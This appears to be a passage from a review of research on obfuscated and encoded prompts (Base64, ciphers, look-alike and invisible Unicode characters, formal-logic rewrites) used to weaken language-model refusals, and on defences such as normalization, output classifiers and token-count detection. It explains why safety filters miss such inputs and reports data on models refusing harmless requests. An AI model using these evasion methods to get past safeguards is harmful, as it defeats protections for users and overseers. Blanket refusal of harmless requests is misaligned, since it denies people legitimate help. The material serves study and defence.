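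Models can read some encoded text because the encoding appeared in their pretraining data. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five models from 2024 to decode harmless text in nine ciphers and encodings, and scored the results from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 to 0.99 on Morse code and two simple letter substitutions. On the other six, no model scored above 0.12. Maskey and colleagues attribute one of these failures partly to an almost eightfold increase in token count. But Morse code also uses several symbols per letter, so a high token count alone probably does not make text unreadable.

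### Mismatched generalization

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) attributed the danger of encoded text to "mismatched generalization", in which a model's safety training doesn't cover all the abilities it learned in pretraining. They argued that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had learned to follow Base64 instructions in pretraining but had probably never been trained to refuse them.

This explanation doesn't depend on the tokenizer. It predicts that a model is most at risk from text it can read but its safety data doesn't cover, so the risk could grow as models learn to read more. In line with this, *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes larger models as vulnerable and discusses "safety-capability parity", the goal of making safeguards as sophisticated as the model.

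### Misreadings and blanket refusals

In recent tests, small open models often misread encoded requests instead of giving harmful answers. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, gave five models 300 harmful English requests in several written forms. A judge model sorted most of the answers into harmful help, safe responses, misreadings and unclear cases. Mistral 7B gave harmful help so often that the table shows it separately from the other four models, two Gemma and two Llama.

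| Form of the request | Harmful help, Mistral | Harmful help, other four | Misread, Mistral | Misread, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 91.0% | 5.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Look-alike letters | 58.7% | 6.4% | 18.3% | 3.3% |
| Invisible characters | 82.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Digits in place of letters | 8.3% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 24.5% |
| Base64 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 96.7% | 57.8% |

Models gave almost no harmful help when requests were encoded in Base64, mainly because they misread them. Of the 343 cases in which a plain request had drawn harmful help, the models misread the Base64 version in 299 and responded safely in only 34. The misreading rates may be somewhat too high, since a human reviewer confirmed only 19 of 29 misreading labels on the harder forms. The rewritten requests also contained extra symbols or wording, so the differences do not come from the encoding alone.

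Models that read the requests more accurately did not give more harmful help in this test. Llama 3.2 3B misread 92% of the Base64 requests and Llama 3.1 8B misread 27%, but neither gave any harmful help with them. Encoded requests also rarely succeeded in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), where three kinds of obfuscation worked 1.3% of the time on average across five open models. Safety training designed to resist attacks lowered that rate to 0.1%.

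A model that refuses an encoded request hasn't necessarily recognized the harm in it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, therefore tested 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. As a control, they also paired the usual instruction about encoded text with a request in plain letters. The table shows the share of requests each model refused.

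| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmful, instruction only | Harmful, look-alikes | Harmless, plain | Harmless, instruction only | Harmless, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 99% | 98% | 10% | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 92% | 88% | 11% | 12% | 33% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96% | 98% | 93% | 16% | 46% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 60% | 91% | 1% | 12% | 64% |

With look-alike letters, Llama refused harmless requests as often as harmful ones. Most of that change came from the instruction alone, with the letters of the request unchanged. In Qwen and Mistral, the look-alike letters caused most of the change. A test using only harmful requests would have rated all four models as safe.

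Tülu could convert letters in a mathematical style back to plain text perfectly, but it refused only 44% of harmful requests written in them, along with 6% of harmless ones. This is what mismatched generalization predicts, although a response that is not a refusal may still be harmless.

Ordinary post-training improved Tülu's handling of look-alike letters. Across the three published stages of its training, the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text and from 20 to 46 points with look-alikes. The training carried over to the unusual characters, but the gap with look-alikes was still about 34 points smaller than in plain text.

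### Tokens or unfamiliar text

Encoding a request changes both its text and its tokens, so these tests do not isolate the tokenizer's effect. Wolf and colleagues kept the text fixed and found that unfamiliar tokens alone can weaken refusals. Researchers could estimate how much of an encoding's effect comes from its tokens by comparing an encoded request with the plain request split into equally many tokens. If refusals weakened much more for the encoded version, the unfamiliar text would be the main cause. No one appears to have published this comparison.

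Results for models that differ only in their tokenizers suggest that unfamiliar characters lower accuracy even when they don't break up whole-word tokens. When Altıntaş and colleagues wrote simple English questions in styled Unicode characters, accuracy fell by an average of 53%. It fell just as much for the model with the byte-level ByT5 tokenizer, which has no whole-word tokens to break up. The model with the tokenizer from Meta's XGLM lost only 11%, because that tokenizer first converts styled letters to plain ones. Look-alike letters reduced accuracy less, by an average of 11%. The loss was 6% for ByT5 and 3% for XGLM and Microsoft's Phi-3, which both use larger tokens. The test had few questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

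Training can also outweigh differences between models. Tao and colleagues found that eight text encoders reacted differently to noise, but after the same short training, noise lowered their accuracy along a common curve. The tests measured accuracy, not refusals.

### Requests in formal logic across ten languages

In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) converted 200 harmful requests into logical notation. They used the same notation in all ten languages and translated only the words inside it. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers in six of the languages, with averages for four open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families.

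| Language | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, logic | Claude Sonnet 4, plain | Claude Sonnet 4, logic | Open models, plain | Open models, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0% | 61.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 8.3% | 70.0% |
| Chinese | 5.5% | 61.5% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 10.8% | 59.1% |
| Arabic | 5.5% | 65.0% | 2.0% | 11.5% | 13.9% | 63.5% |
| Bengali | 8.0% | 63.0% | 1.5% | 8.5% | 38.0% | 45.3% |
| Swahili | 5.5% | 62.0% | 6.0% | 29.5% | 33.6% | 36.1% |
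| Telugu | 4.0% | 54.5% | 2.5% | 6.0% | 45.6% | 28.4% |

For the open models, logical notation reversed the usual safety ranking of the languages. English went from the safest of the six to the least safe, while Telugu's rate of unsafe answers fell. Atil and colleagues suggest that models interpret unusual requests better in their stronger languages. The scoring supports this, because answers judged invalid did not count as unsafe. GPT-4o had similar unsafe rates in English, Bengali and Swahili, which would be expected if it could interpret the notation in all three.

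The tokenizer explains little of this pattern. Most tokenizers split Telugu into smaller pieces than English, yet with logical notation, both GPT-4o and the open models gave fewer unsafe answers in Telugu than in English. Claude Sonnet 4's highest rate of unsafe answers was in Swahili, which uses Latin letters.

Stronger models are not consistently safer or less safe with such requests. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to logical requests about as often as the open models did in English. Claude Sonnet 4 usually explained the danger or treated the request as an exercise in logic. Across all languages and kinds of request, the 70-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 8-billion-parameter one, but the two Qwen models did not differ significantly.

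*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025) reports how often models refused malware requests. In one cipher category, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview refused 98% of requests, GPT-4o refused 74% and Mistral Large refused 59%. In low-resource languages, their refusal rates were lower, at 65%, 54% and 14%. The ability to read encoded text therefore does not by itself determine how safe a model is, and low-resource languages can be a larger problem than ciphers. These models are now old, and the results may not hold for current ones.

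### Filters with a different tokenizer

Many services add a separate safety filter, often a smaller language model with its own tokenizer. One of the two tokenizers may convert styled letters to plain ones or replace rare characters with a placeholder, while the other preserves them. The filter then checks a different version of the text from the one the main model answers.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends testing that both tokenizers treat invisible and look-alike characters the same way, and checking the raw text alongside a normalized version. It does not measure how often a mismatch lets harmful requests through, and no other study seems to have done so.

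Filters also fail because they cannot read an encoding that the main model can. Maskey and colleagues asked GPT-4o to decode harmful instructions in four ciphers and encodings. Without a filter, it decoded 42% of them exactly. When the safety classifier Llama Guard checked only the encoded input, the rate was 41%. When Llama Guard checked the output, the rate fell to 5%, and GPT-4o still decoded harmless text equally well. Llama Guard's tokenizer was the same in both positions, so the improvement came from checking readable text.

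Checking the output could block legitimate requests, because decoding a harmful instruction is different from carrying it out. For example, a content moderator might need the decoded text to decide whether to remove a message.

Decoding the input before filtering it would also make it readable, but only if the service recognizes the encoding. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that its input scanner, part of a defence for automated payments, caught look-alike and invisible characters but needed a separate decoding step for Base64. If text had been encoded several times, the service would have to decode and scan it repeatedly until decoding no longer changed it.

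### Token counts as a warning sign

Encoded text needs more tokens than plain text, so a service can try to detect it by looking for unusually few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan tested this on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. A threshold between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer, separated plain from encoded prompts with at least 99.7% accuracy.

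The method worked much less well for languages such as Chinese and Arabic. Chinese words usually have only one or two characters, so most ordinary Chinese text would fall below the English threshold for characters per token, even with an excellent tokenizer. Khmer text split into single bytes has about a third of a character per token. A service that applied the English threshold to everyone would block people writing in these languages.

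Zychlinski and Kainan propose using a second tokenizer, trained on English, to identify such scripts and treat them separately. They did not test encoded text in those scripts. Exempting these scripts would avoid false alarms but leave their users without this protection.

### Normalizing characters

Normalization converts different versions of a character to one standard form before the tokenizer or filter processes the text. The Unicode procedure NFKC turns styled letters into plain ones, but it leaves look-alikes from other scripts unchanged. A service needs a separate table for these, and *Stringalign* (2026) notes that Unicode publishes lists of characters that people may confuse.

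In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), look-alike letters let 41% of machine-written texts evade a detector of AI-generated text. NFKC had no effect on that rate, while a table of look-alikes cut it to 2%. *Baszta* (2026) tested a similar method on a Polish safety classifier. Look-alikes changed 5.5% of the classifier's labels, and normalization eliminated those changes. Replacing letters with digits changed 7.1% of the labels, and normalization reduced that to 2.4%.

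*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on another detector of AI-generated text, recommends training the detector on raw text and normalizing only when it is in use. Normalizing the training text would remove unusual characters that the detector could learn from.

Normalization can damage legitimate text. The *DeBERTa-ConPara* procedure removes accents, other combining marks and invisible formatting characters. This would delete Yoruba tone marks and, depending on the implementation, many vowel signs in South and Southeast Asian scripts. Altıntaş and colleagues note that Farsi uses invisible characters to control how letters join. Misplaced invisible characters lowered accuracy by 24% in Farsi but had almost no effect in Chinese.

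A table that converts Cyrillic look-alikes to Latin letters has a similar problem. It is meant to repair words that mix the two scripts, but if a service applied it to all text, it would turn ordinary Ukrainian words into such mixtures. The service could avoid most of this damage by converting only words that already mix scripts, or by normalizing a copy for the filter and giving the main model the original.

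### Checking the answer with the request

An output filter can also fail if the model disguises its answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic therefore replaced separate input and output filters with one that reads the answer together with the request (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). Human testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and two in 226,000 against the new one. At the old rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 attempts, so the difference could be due to chance.

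The final version adds a probe that reads the main model's activations. The probe uses the same tokens as the model, so there can be no tokenizer mismatch between them. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues do not report false alarms by language, so the rate could be higher for rare scripts despite the low average.

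### Byte-level models

A model that reads raw bytes avoids the sudden change in tokens when a single character changes. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) compared 7-billion-parameter models on programming tasks. The byte-level model solved fewer of the original tasks than the model with a tokenizer (26.2% against 32.9%) but more of the altered ones (18.7% against 14.9%). A model trained mostly on tokenized text and partly on bytes matched the tokenizer model on the original tasks (32.9%) and scored slightly higher than the byte-level model on the altered ones (19.1%). Much of the gain on altered tasks came from handling changes in spacing and indentation, so it may not apply to encoded requests.

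Developers can also convert a model trained on tokens into one that reads bytes. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) reports that a converted Llama 3.2 model handled some kinds of character noise better than the original after the first stage of conversion, but a second stage weakened this advantage.

None of these studies tested whether byte-level models refuse harmful requests more reliably. Such models would also increase sequence length most for scripts that need several bytes per character, so Burmese users, for example, would face higher costs and fit less text into the input limit.
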